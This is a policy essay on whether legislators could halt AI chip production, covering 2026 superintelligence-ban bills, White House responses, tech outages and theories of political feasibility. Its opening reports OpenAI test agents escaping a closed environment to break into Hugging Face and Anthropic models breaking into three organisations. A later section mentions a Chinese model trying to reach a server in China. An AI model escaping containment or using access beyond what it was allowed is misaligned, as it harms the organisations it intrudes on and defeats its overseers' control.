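In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. OpenAI had meant to test its models' hacking skills in a closed environment, but the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes those break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the models with internet access.

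The attack only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested worse to come, but it affected few people outside the industry. It mattered mostly because it changed how legislators saw the problem. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* credits it with making some of them more aware of superintelligence as a security risk.

Many members of Congress responded by promoting existing bills. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills and cited the escaped agents as the reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Existing proposals included the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would fine violators at least $1 million a day and had gone to a Senate committee the previous autumn. Representatives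 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also circulated a draft of their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. This is what Kingdon's model predicts, except that the attack did not get either measure passed.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August, telling the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development or face action in the Senate (TechSpot, *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*, 2026).

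Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. He warned that developers of superintelligence "believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Miotti, founder of ControlAI. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the Labour MP Darren Jones then wrote to the prime minister and the OECD, asking for the United Nations to intervene.

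Coxon's resignation changed what politicians said more than what they proposed. Sanders had already announced his bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had already written the British one, so the group could use the attention from the resignation immediately. Miotti called the outcry a "prime opportunity" for governments to start working towards an international ban.

Insiders also made the bills harder to dismiss as the work of people who do not understand AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer were among those who endorsed Sanders's bill by name. The engineer stressed that he was not speaking for his employer.

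The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Companies then made voluntary promises. In Kingdon's terms this was a change in politics, because the industry was no longer united in opposing restraint. But Nvidia, which has the most to lose from a chip halt, still opposed a slowdown.

### The bills to ban superintelligence

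Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's main rule would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an "advanced" system, or releasing a new one, until a new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. An advanced system is generally one that took at least $10^{25}$ operations to train. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

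The bill would limit training but not chips, which would make it hard to enforce. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 290,000 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about a month and is large enough for outsiders usually to spot, but a cluster of 1,000, which outsiders often miss, could still reach the threshold in nearly ten months. Better methods would also let developers do more with models below the threshold, although the new department could adjust it every year.

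The British bill, which Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors" to superintelligence. Mondaq describes these as any resources or inputs that developers could use to build it. A minister might count chips as precursors, but Britain has no factories that make advanced AI chips. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

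Sanders introduced the American bill that would affect chip makers most, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in March, before any of the summer's incidents. It would stop the construction of new AI data centers and the "upgrading" of existing ones, so it would probably prevent companies from putting newer chips in old buildings. It would also ban chip exports for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable safeguards, which at first would probably mean nearly every country.

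The bills with support from both parties have a different purpose. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, is promoting the GAIN AI Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The sponsors of the bill, formally the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, has sponsors ranging from Elizabeth Warren on the left to Tom Cotton on the right, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

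| Bill | Main sponsors | Progress | What it would do about chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | In committee in both chambers in early November | Makes export controls part of US policy against superintelligence |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Sobel | Due for its second reading on 13 November, without government support | Might allow ministers to restrict chips as "precursors" |
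| Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | Went to a Senate committee in March | Stops most sales for AI data centers, at home and abroad |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks, Schumer | Went to a Senate committee in November 2025; an attempt to add it to that year's defense bill failed | Gives American buyers priority over buyers in countries such as China |
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks, Warren, Cotton | Senators have reportedly agreed to add it to this year's defense bill | Restricts sales to China |

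None of the five would limit how many AI chips factories may make. No American president, congressional leader or major party figure appears to have endorsed a production halt or felt the need to reject one specifically. The limits that party leaders support are meant to keep chips away from China, and the GAIN AI Act would give American companies first claim on the chips.

Any American bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. The day after the midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the superintelligence ban, called on Democrats to make it a priority from "day 1". Several possible presidential candidates for 2028 have also published plans for AI, so a later version could have more powerful sponsors.

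### Responses from the White House

According to Miotti, Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The quotation is one of the most useful to opponents of superintelligence, but no bill or order followed. It matters for the Overton window because it shows that a senior Republican can say this in public. However, a company can agree with the remark and continue its work by denying that the description applies to its own AI.

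President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth" and that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

Trump also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. This could cause trouble for Sanders and Casar, because if the government calls every chatbot super intelligence, voters may take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on chatbots.

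On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms include no commitment from Nvidia on how many chips it sells.

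By early December, the events of the summer and autumn had produced speeches, bills and voluntary promises, but no federal law that slows AI development. The chip export controls in the defense bill are closer to passing, but much of their progress came from a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and China.

### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA). This was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013, according to an analysis cited in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). Conspiracy theories about a cyberattack spread online, and some people in the United States and Britain rushed to buy generators, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack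 conspiracy fears* (2026).

The air traffic failure has the most detailed explanation. Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress the preliminary findings on 1 December. A contractor's technician was trying to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and did not realise the fiber-optic line had a fault. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that he forced the installation through and the network flooded with signals. The contractor, L3Harris, also blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

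The other organisations also gave ordinary explanations: software bugs at Microsoft and JPMorgan, a faulty update at Apple, and maintenance at the NSA. Officials have found no evidence of a cyberattack or an attack by AI. Senator Mark Warner, who will chair the Intelligence Committee from January, thinks many of the outages, though not the FAA failure, happened because organisations rushed to fix flaws that AI had found. His theory is plausible, but the public explanations do not establish it.

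Politicians used the outages to promote things they already wanted:

- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for an overhaul of air traffic control that began last year, to $50 billion. Trump called Congress's new willingness to pay a "silver lining". Several key lawmakers doubt that Congress will approve the full amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).
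- Warner called for Congress to pass an AI bill that he had introduced in the summer, as WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* reports. He also wants companies to have to disclose AI risks.
- Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for defensive AI tools and security standards for AI agents. They had asked for a national AI safety and cyberdefense strategy a month earlier (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026)).

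The outages disrupted more lives than any of the year's other shocks, but nobody in this list responded by proposing to slow AI down. Acting on the Cantwell–Rounds letter would probably increase demand for chips, because defensive tools need them too.

### Would a larger shock make a chip halt possible?

Some supporters of limits on chips expect a worse incident to change minds. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in Westminster that there was a serious chance of a "Chernobyl-sized" AI disaster, Mynet reports. His examples were coordinated sabotage of financial systems, communications or power grids.

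Nuclear power survived the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986. Five months later, governments agreed treaties on reporting accidents and helping one another, building on guidelines that international officials had already written. The Soviet Union kept other reactors at Chernobyl running, and the last closed only in 2000. The 2011 accident at Fukushima had a much greater effect in Germany, thousands of miles away, where the government shut the seven oldest reactors within days and parliament voted that summer to close the rest by 2022. Germany already had a plan, from a phase-out law passed in 2002, and a large party that had wanted to end nuclear power for decades. It could also act without waiting for a rival to close reactors too.

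Governments can move even faster than that. In January 2020 hardly any American politician would have proposed closing schools, restaurants and most offices. California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March, and within about three weeks more than 40 states had done the same. The Senate approved a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to none. These events are evidence against the claim that a democracy would never close a profitable industry.

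But the Covid closures had several advantages that a chip halt would lack:

| | Covid closures | AI chip halt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hospitals filled, and officials counted deaths every day | Mostly a forecast, even after a serious incident |
| Ready measure | Pandemic plans, examples abroad and existing state powers | Research papers and a draft treaty, but no bill |
| Effect | Fewer infections within weeks | No immediate effect on chips already in use |
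| Need for other countries | A state gained from its own closures | Much of the benefit depends on China |
| Reversal | A governor could end an order with a signature | Factories lose staff and skills |
| Intended length | Weeks at first | About ten years for the hardwired pause |

Covid also shows that the prediction drawn from Kingdon and Birkland is too strong if it means that only finished plans can succeed. Federal guidance from 2007 recommended closing schools in a severe pandemic, but governors went well beyond it by ordering healthy adults to stay at home, partly copying the recent lockdowns in China and Italy. A frightened government can improvise if the measure is simple and another government has tried it. No government has yet halted AI chip production, so the first to do so would have no example to copy.

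The last three rows of the table point to a bigger problem for a chip halt. Most states began lifting their closures within about two months, and leaders could accept the enormous cost partly because they expected it to be brief. Governments took much longer to agree on how to prevent the next pandemic, adopting an international agreement only in May 2025, after the United States had left the negotiations. A chip halt resembles that agreement more than a stay-at-home order, because it would impose a definite cost now to prevent a future danger.

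In an emergency, such as AI agents attacking power grids, officials would want to switch off the agents or the data centers running them. Halting the production of new chips would do nothing about an attack already under way. A halt would have to come later, as the Oil Pollution Act did, when the fear had faded and companies had had time to organise against it.

Whether a disaster led to limits on chip production would depend on its type as well as its size. If terrorists made a virus with the help of a small model that anyone can download, Congress would probably restrict such models or the laboratories that sell genetic material instead of chips, because running the model takes very few chips. A disaster during the training of a giant new model would be a much stronger argument for halting chip production, because training the next such model would require a similar cluster.

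People would also have to agree that AI was responsible. Bedford needed nearly three weeks to give Congress even a preliminary account of one router. After a real attack by AI agents, companies and foreign governments would have strong reasons to dispute the evidence, and the opportunity to act might pass before investigators finished.

A larger shock would therefore make a chip halt more likely, but probably wouldn't be enough alone. It would help most if there were already a bill, a powerful sponsor and an early understanding with China. Without them, Congress would be more likely to adopt a measure that was more readily available, such as requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. Campaigners who want to be ready for a shock would do better to look for a sponsor now than after it happens.

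### How a shock could make a halt less likely

One danger is that weak measures will reduce the pressure for strong ones. The White House accord gave Trump and the companies a measure they could cite within days of the Sanders–Casar bill. There is no direct evidence that the accord reduced support for the bill, which had little chance in a Republican Congress anyway. A senator citing the accord as a reason to vote against binding rules would be better evidence.

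A shock could also speed up the race. Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when leaders present an issue as a threat to national survival and so justify measures that normal politics would not allow. Governments often respond to a security threat by building more of the technology, although campaigners hope that securitising AI would lead to a halt. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States created NASA and spent heavily on missiles and science education.

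The Cantwell–Rounds letter shows how this could happen with AI. Among other incidents, it mentions a test in which Qwen, a Chinese model, tried to connect to a server in China. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026), the senators acknowledged that this does not establish malicious intent. But if the next serious incident involves a Chinese model, many in Congress will want American companies to move faster. A joint halt would be more likely after an incident that nobody could blame on a rival.

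The conservative site RedState has already attacked the proposed superintelligence ban. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) presents it as a socialist plan for government control and repeats a claim that Sanders's bill "was drafted in London". According to the TIME passage it quotes, ControlAI wrote the British bill and only consulted on the American one. The accusation could still hurt the bill, which needs Republican votes in the Senate. Sanders and Casar may have made it easier to believe by describing their bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". An open letter against superintelligence in October 2025 avoided this problem because its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice.

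Some people also oppose a pause because of what they could lose. When Ansari called for one after the midterms, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Such appeals would become more common during an actual halt.

The backlash against the Covid closures outlasted the closures. By September 2021, at least 26 US states had passed laws weakening the powers of public health officials, according to Kaiser Health News. Politicians who passed a chip halt in a panic would have to defend it against a similar backlash for years, after the incident that prompted it had left the news.

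## How judging a policy infeasible affects whether it is considered

Supporters of a chip halt argue that people call it infeasible without examining it, and that this helps keep it infeasible. A funder who thinks no government would close chip factories won't pay anyone to work out how to do it, which leaves legislators without a plan to introduce and pollsters without a proposal to ask about. The lack of plans, bills and polls later looks like evidence that a halt is infeasible.

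The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. Whether a chip halt resembles the bank depends on how much its chances would improve if people worked on it. Suppose that funders, experts and legislators make an effort only when they expect at least a 10% chance of success:

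| | Chance of a halt if nobody works on it | Chance if many people do | Result of pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort matters a lot | 2% | 20% | The chance stays at 2%, which seems to prove the pessimists right |
| Effort matters little | 2% | 3% | People avoid wasting their time |

In the first case, optimists would also turn out to be right, because their work would raise the chance to the 20% they expected. Neither group would learn from experience that things could have gone differently.

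Nobody knows which row of the table describes a halt to advanced AI chip production. The argument that doubting a proposal can make it fail is also easy to abuse, since a campaigner can use it against any critic. Governments also have to reject most ideas without a full study. The argument is convincing only with evidence that people neglected the idea, hid their support for it or misjudged what others wanted.

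### Who studied the idea, and when

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts described such neglect among people who worried about AI. She wrote that they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence and found it very hard. Yet they dismissed the alternative of stopping people from building a dangerous one, because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace thought this was a double standard, since they worked very hard on enormous technical problems but treated political problems of perhaps similar size as a reason to give up.

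Grace suggested several causes: people pictured sabotage or a world government instead of ordinary lobbying and regulation, some had friends at AI companies, and some thought a delay was worthless unless it could last forever. She also noticed that people who called a policy infeasible often meant "infeasible for us". If the United States would accept limits but fears that China would not, China is in a good position to propose them, and an adviser could make that case in Beijing.

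She disputed the belief that profitable technologies are unstoppable, citing examples such as human cloning and genetic engineering. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. These examples show that societies sometimes give up a great deal out of caution, but they are weak precedents for AI chips because no government expected a vaccine to give it a decisive military advantage.

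Her long list of ways to slow AI included a single line on regulating the production and trade of computing hardware. MIRI's technical plan for a chip production moratorium appeared two and a half years later, and more detailed proposals have followed, so some people have now worked out details. The political work is further behind, with no bill and no prominent poll on a chip halt.

There is less evidence for the claim that funders avoid the subject. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a commenter asked how PauseAI was telling its volunteers that it had money only until October. This suggests that the group was short of money but does not show why. Funders might have thought a pause infeasible or undesirable, or doubted that PauseAI could achieve it.

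Publicly asking for a pause seems to have led people to study it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and that autumn a group of people who all considered AI dangerous debated pausing it. Scott Alexander summarised their positions in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Some wanted to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted to pause until a regulator existed, or to stop entirely.

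The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Companies would probably need six months to prepare their next large model anyway, and a short pause might let less careful developers catch up. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was so watered down that people signed it only to show support for one of the positions it compromised between. Weakening a demand until everyone will sign it may therefore leave nobody who wants governments to adopt it.

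### Why people might hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that each person has a threshold of public support that a view must reach before that person will admit to sharing it.

Small differences in how many colleagues politicians wait for before backing a policy publicly can have large effects. Imagine ten senators who privately favour a chip halt. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up supporting a halt in public. If the second senator instead waits for two colleagues, the first remains alone, and a journalist would count one public supporter rather than ten, although private support is the same.

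Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. A few months later, 76% of East Germans polled said the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Many had disliked the government without realising how many of their neighbours did too.

The theory explains surprises better than it predicts them, because people who say nothing about a chip halt may secretly support it, but they may also oppose it or have never thought about it. The best evidence of hidden support among politicians comes from private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares describes a dinner at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry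 was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares also wrote that several members of Congress had praised his forthcoming book in private but that none would yet endorse it publicly. Fifteen months later, Sanders and Casar introduced their bills to ban superintelligence. That sequence fits Kuran's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that some minds changed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the meantime. Nobody has reported a similar group of politicians who privately want to stop chip production.

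### What politicians get wrong about voters

Even a politician who wants to follow public opinion can misjudge it. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports surveys of 3,765 American politicians. In the main survey, in October 2014, about 1,800 state legislators and candidates estimated what share of people in their district agreed with various policies. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with the answers 56,200 members of the public gave to nearly identical questions.

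| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% |
| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On average, politicians overestimated how conservative voters were on every issue in the study. They had some knowledge of their voters, since politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates. Republicans accounted for much of the average error, but Democrats also overestimated support for conservative policies. Only about a fifth of the invited politicians took part, but their districts were much like the rest.

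Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians give too much weight to the people who contact them. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. If this explanation is right, the error could reverse if different people start contacting politicians.

Other research suggests that politicians and officials also assume the public shares their views. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a researcher describes finding that this tendency is large and persistent among elites. The interviewer notes that the study gives less support to a general conservative bias.

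The two explanations make different predictions about AI. If politicians listen to whoever contacts them, a member of Congress who mostly meets Nvidia's lobbyists should underestimate support for slowing AI, while a county official facing angry neighbours of a data center might overestimate it. If politicians project their own views, those enthusiastic about AI should underestimate support for a pause and those worried about it should overestimate that support, regardless of who contacts them. Fewer than 1% of ordinary citizens took part in formal AI policy consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025).

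No published study appears to have measured what legislators think voters want on AI. Researchers could ask legislators to estimate the share of voters who would pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and compare their answers with CNBC's figure of 52%. The same comparison is not yet possible for a halt to chip production, because no one has measured voter support for it.

Correcting politicians' misperceptions of public opinion might help. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or the results of one poll, changed how legislators voted. But misperception explains only part of the gap between public opinion and law. When the Senate voted on wider background checks for gun buyers in April 2013, national polls showing about 90% support were widely known in Washington. The measure won 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Many of the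 senators who opposed it presumably knew about the polls but cared more about the voters who would punish them for supporting it.

### What voters get wrong about each other

Voters also underestimate each other's support for policies. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans to estimate how many other Americans supported four major climate policies. The average estimates were 37–43%, while actual support in polls was 66–80%. For a carbon tax, the average estimate was 37% and actual support was 67%. Depending on the question, 79–88% of people guessed too low. Democrats and Republicans both underestimated support, as did people in every state.

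People who are unsure of a percentage often guess near the middle, which would pull estimates of a large majority down towards 50%. This guessing cannot explain averages below 50%, so most of the respondents seem to have mistaken a majority for a minority.

The figures for actual support may be too high, though. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* reports evidence from list experiments in Germany and the United States. In a list experiment, people say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Half of them, chosen at random, see an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with that statement, without anyone having to admit it. If some people hide their doubts about climate change from pollsters, part of the gap that Sparkman and colleagues found might exist because people correctly guess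 that support is lower than polls show.

Many of the 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may say little about it because they think few others agree. But some may have given that answer because it sounded responsible. A useful survey would ask people what they want and what they think others want, and use a list experiment to check whether they are stating their real views.

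### Does candour cost influence?

The dispute over how openly to ask for a halt became public in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* in *TIME*. He had not signed the open letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, close all large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

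At a White House briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Opponents have quoted the line about airstrikes ever since, often leaving out that he was describing how countries would enforce an agreement. But two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though none of those companies endorsed a shutdown. The article clearly did not make the risk of extinction impossible to discuss, and it may have made it easier to discuss or had no effect.

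Much of the ridicule was aimed at the prediction and the airstrikes rather than at controlling hardware. Congress is now close to requiring a weaker form of GPU tracking, though only for exported chips and mostly because of China. Advocates can therefore say openly that they want a halt without describing the most alarming way to enforce it.

In *A case for courage*, Soares argues that people who fear extinction lose influence by asking for mild measures. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares describes it as more or less requiring annual safety reports, though it would also have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had not been alarming enough. He reasoned that nobody who believed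 everyone might die would ask for annual reports, so politicians suspected that established companies wanted to keep out competitors.

Soares admits that the veto fits both theories. Later events support his friend's theory more. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It passed within a year of the veto, while the bills to ban superintelligence were still in committee a year after that. But SB 53 does not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, so its passage would not persuade someone who thinks only a halt would help.

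Soares cites the reception of his own book as evidence that candour works. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. The seven were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the result would be consistent with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements surprised the friend who had worked on SB 1047, but endorsing a book is a much smaller commitment than voting to close an industry. Soares accepts that if candour worked in 2025, that would not show it would have worked in 2023.

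Some people who share his fears answered that confidence is useful but that advocates should not treat a claim as obvious when their audience finds it strange. They also worry that an adviser who makes an extreme demand will lose access to officials, who may then ignore the adviser's warnings about smaller matters. A congressional aide or a think tank that works with both parties has much more access to lose than a protest group does. Advocates could limit this loss by dividing the work, with campaigners asking for a halt while other groups write tracking rules.

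### Radical demands and radical tactics

A division of labour works only if the campaigners do not discredit everyone else. Some activists expect an extreme demand to make a moderate one look reasonable instead, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants first read about a campaign group whose agenda and tactics were each randomly set to be moderate or radical. In the climate experiment, the moderate agenda was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones included damaging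 companies' property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Its average support in the climate experiment, out of 100, was:

| | First group has a moderate agenda | First group has a radical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **First group uses moderate tactics** | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| **First group uses radical tactics** | 73.5 | 72.8 |

The first group's radical tactics raised support for the second group by about four points, because they made the second group seem less radical. The radical agenda changed support by only about half a point, which could easily be chance. With this many participants, the agenda is unlikely to have had an effect larger than about three points in either direction. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result.

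A peaceful campaign to close chip factories would probably not make chip tracking more attractive to the public or damage the groups promoting tracking. The demand might still hurt the group that makes it. In the animal rights experiment, when a group adopted a radical agenda, its average rating fell from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger drop than radical tactics caused.

The experiments do not justify radical tactics. The gain for moderates was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment, and Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession may have exaggerated the contrast between them. Opponents can also persuade people that the two groups are the same. The participants were members of the public, who do not have to decide whether to meet with a group's lobbyist.

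The effect may extend beyond the laboratory. In a survey of 1,415 members of the British public, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil, a group known for disruptive protests, also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. But nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI campaigns and, unlike with climate change, the public knows few of the groups involved. If people cannot tell these groups apart, one group's behaviour is more likely to affect the reputation of all.

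That possibility became a practical concern when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the threat purportedly came from an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI had to issue a statement about the incident even though nobody had accused it of involvement.

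### Should feasibility limit what advisers recommend?

The philosopher David Estlund argues that people can have a duty to do something even if they are unlikely to do it. He observes that a professor is able to dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he almost certainly won't. Someone who dumps rubbish by the road cannot escape blame by saying he is too selfish to stop. In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund criticises philosophers who lower their standards of justice to match how people are likely to behave.

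If Estlund is right, the prediction that Congress will never halt chip production does not refute the claim that it ought to. The prediction would refute the claim only if Congress were unable to halt production, and Congress has the power to pass such a law. The claim might still be false for other reasons, such as that the costs of a halt exceed the benefits.

But Estlund is writing about what is right, and he accepts that practical proposals have to take account of how people will behave. A well-known example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter shows why. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. He is able to do this, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. Accepting would therefore produce the worst result, because nobody else would write the review either.

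A government that started a chip halt and abandoned it would be in a similar position. Suppose that a halt which lasts is worth 10, one that collapses after two years is worth −3 because of the wasted cost and lost trust, and a law on chip tracking is worth 2. If $k$ is the chance that the halt lasts, an adviser should recommend it over tracking only if:

$$10k - 3(1 - k) > 2$$

This requires $k$ to be above about 38%. An adviser might recommend a halt that makes things worse by ignoring this chance, or reject a halt worth trying by assuming it will fail. The numbers are invented, but any adviser who compares the two policies has to make an estimate like this.

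Advice about feasibility can also become circular. If a senator asks what to do about AI and an adviser leaves out a chip halt because senators would not support one, the adviser has treated the senator's own future choice as fixed. The same advice makes more sense for a small charity, which cannot control how senators vote. An adviser can avoid the problem by telling the senator separately which policy would be best, how likely it is to pass and last, and what to do if it fails. This is as candid as Soares wants and still gives the senator something to do this year.

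Pablo Gilabert, who proposed the comparative test of feasibility with Holly Lawford-Smith, adds the idea of dynamic duties. When people cannot yet achieve something important, they may still have a duty to increase their power to achieve it later. For a chip halt, this could mean funding better inspection tools, drafting a bill or polling voters on the actual proposal. It would not require anyone to campaign for a halt now, and someone who doubts that a halt is desirable could support much of this work to find out whether it is.

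Dynamic duties compete with other uses of money and attention, and they are weaker when the goal is less valuable or preparation is unlikely to help. They can also become an excuse for never acting. A government could guard against that by deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop preparing and halt chip production.

### Testing a claim of infeasibility

Someone who says a chip halt is infeasible should be able to name who would block it, how, and what would change the blockers' minds. These details make the claim specific enough for others to check.

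| Claim | Who would block a halt, and how | What might change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| "The Senate would never pass it" | Republican senators, who will hold 44 seats and need 41 to stop most bills | A Republican sponsor, or polls in their own states that ask about a chip halt and mention its cost |
| "The president would veto it" | Trump, whose veto would stand unless two thirds of both chambers overrode it | An agreement with China that he had negotiated himself |
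| "The industry would defeat it" | Nvidia and its suppliers, through lobbying, election spending and lawsuits | Possibly nothing, so supporters would have to outvote them or win over competitors such as AMD |
| "China would never agree" | Xi Jinping and the party leadership, by refusing inspections and keeping Huawei's production going | Evidence that China could not control superintelligence either, or American limits that did not lock in China's disadvantage |

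The last column matters most. If a poll or a better inspection method might change the mind of someone who can block a halt, somebody can produce it, and calling the halt infeasible means that this work hasn't been done yet. If nothing short of a different president would help, campaigners can prepare for the next election instead of lobbying the current president. If nothing would change the blocker's mind and nobody can get around them, the halt is infeasible for now, and more effort would be wasted.

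The same test applies to campaigners who call a halt feasible. They should be able to name the Republican senators who might vote for it and explain why those senators would still support it after the first year of losses.
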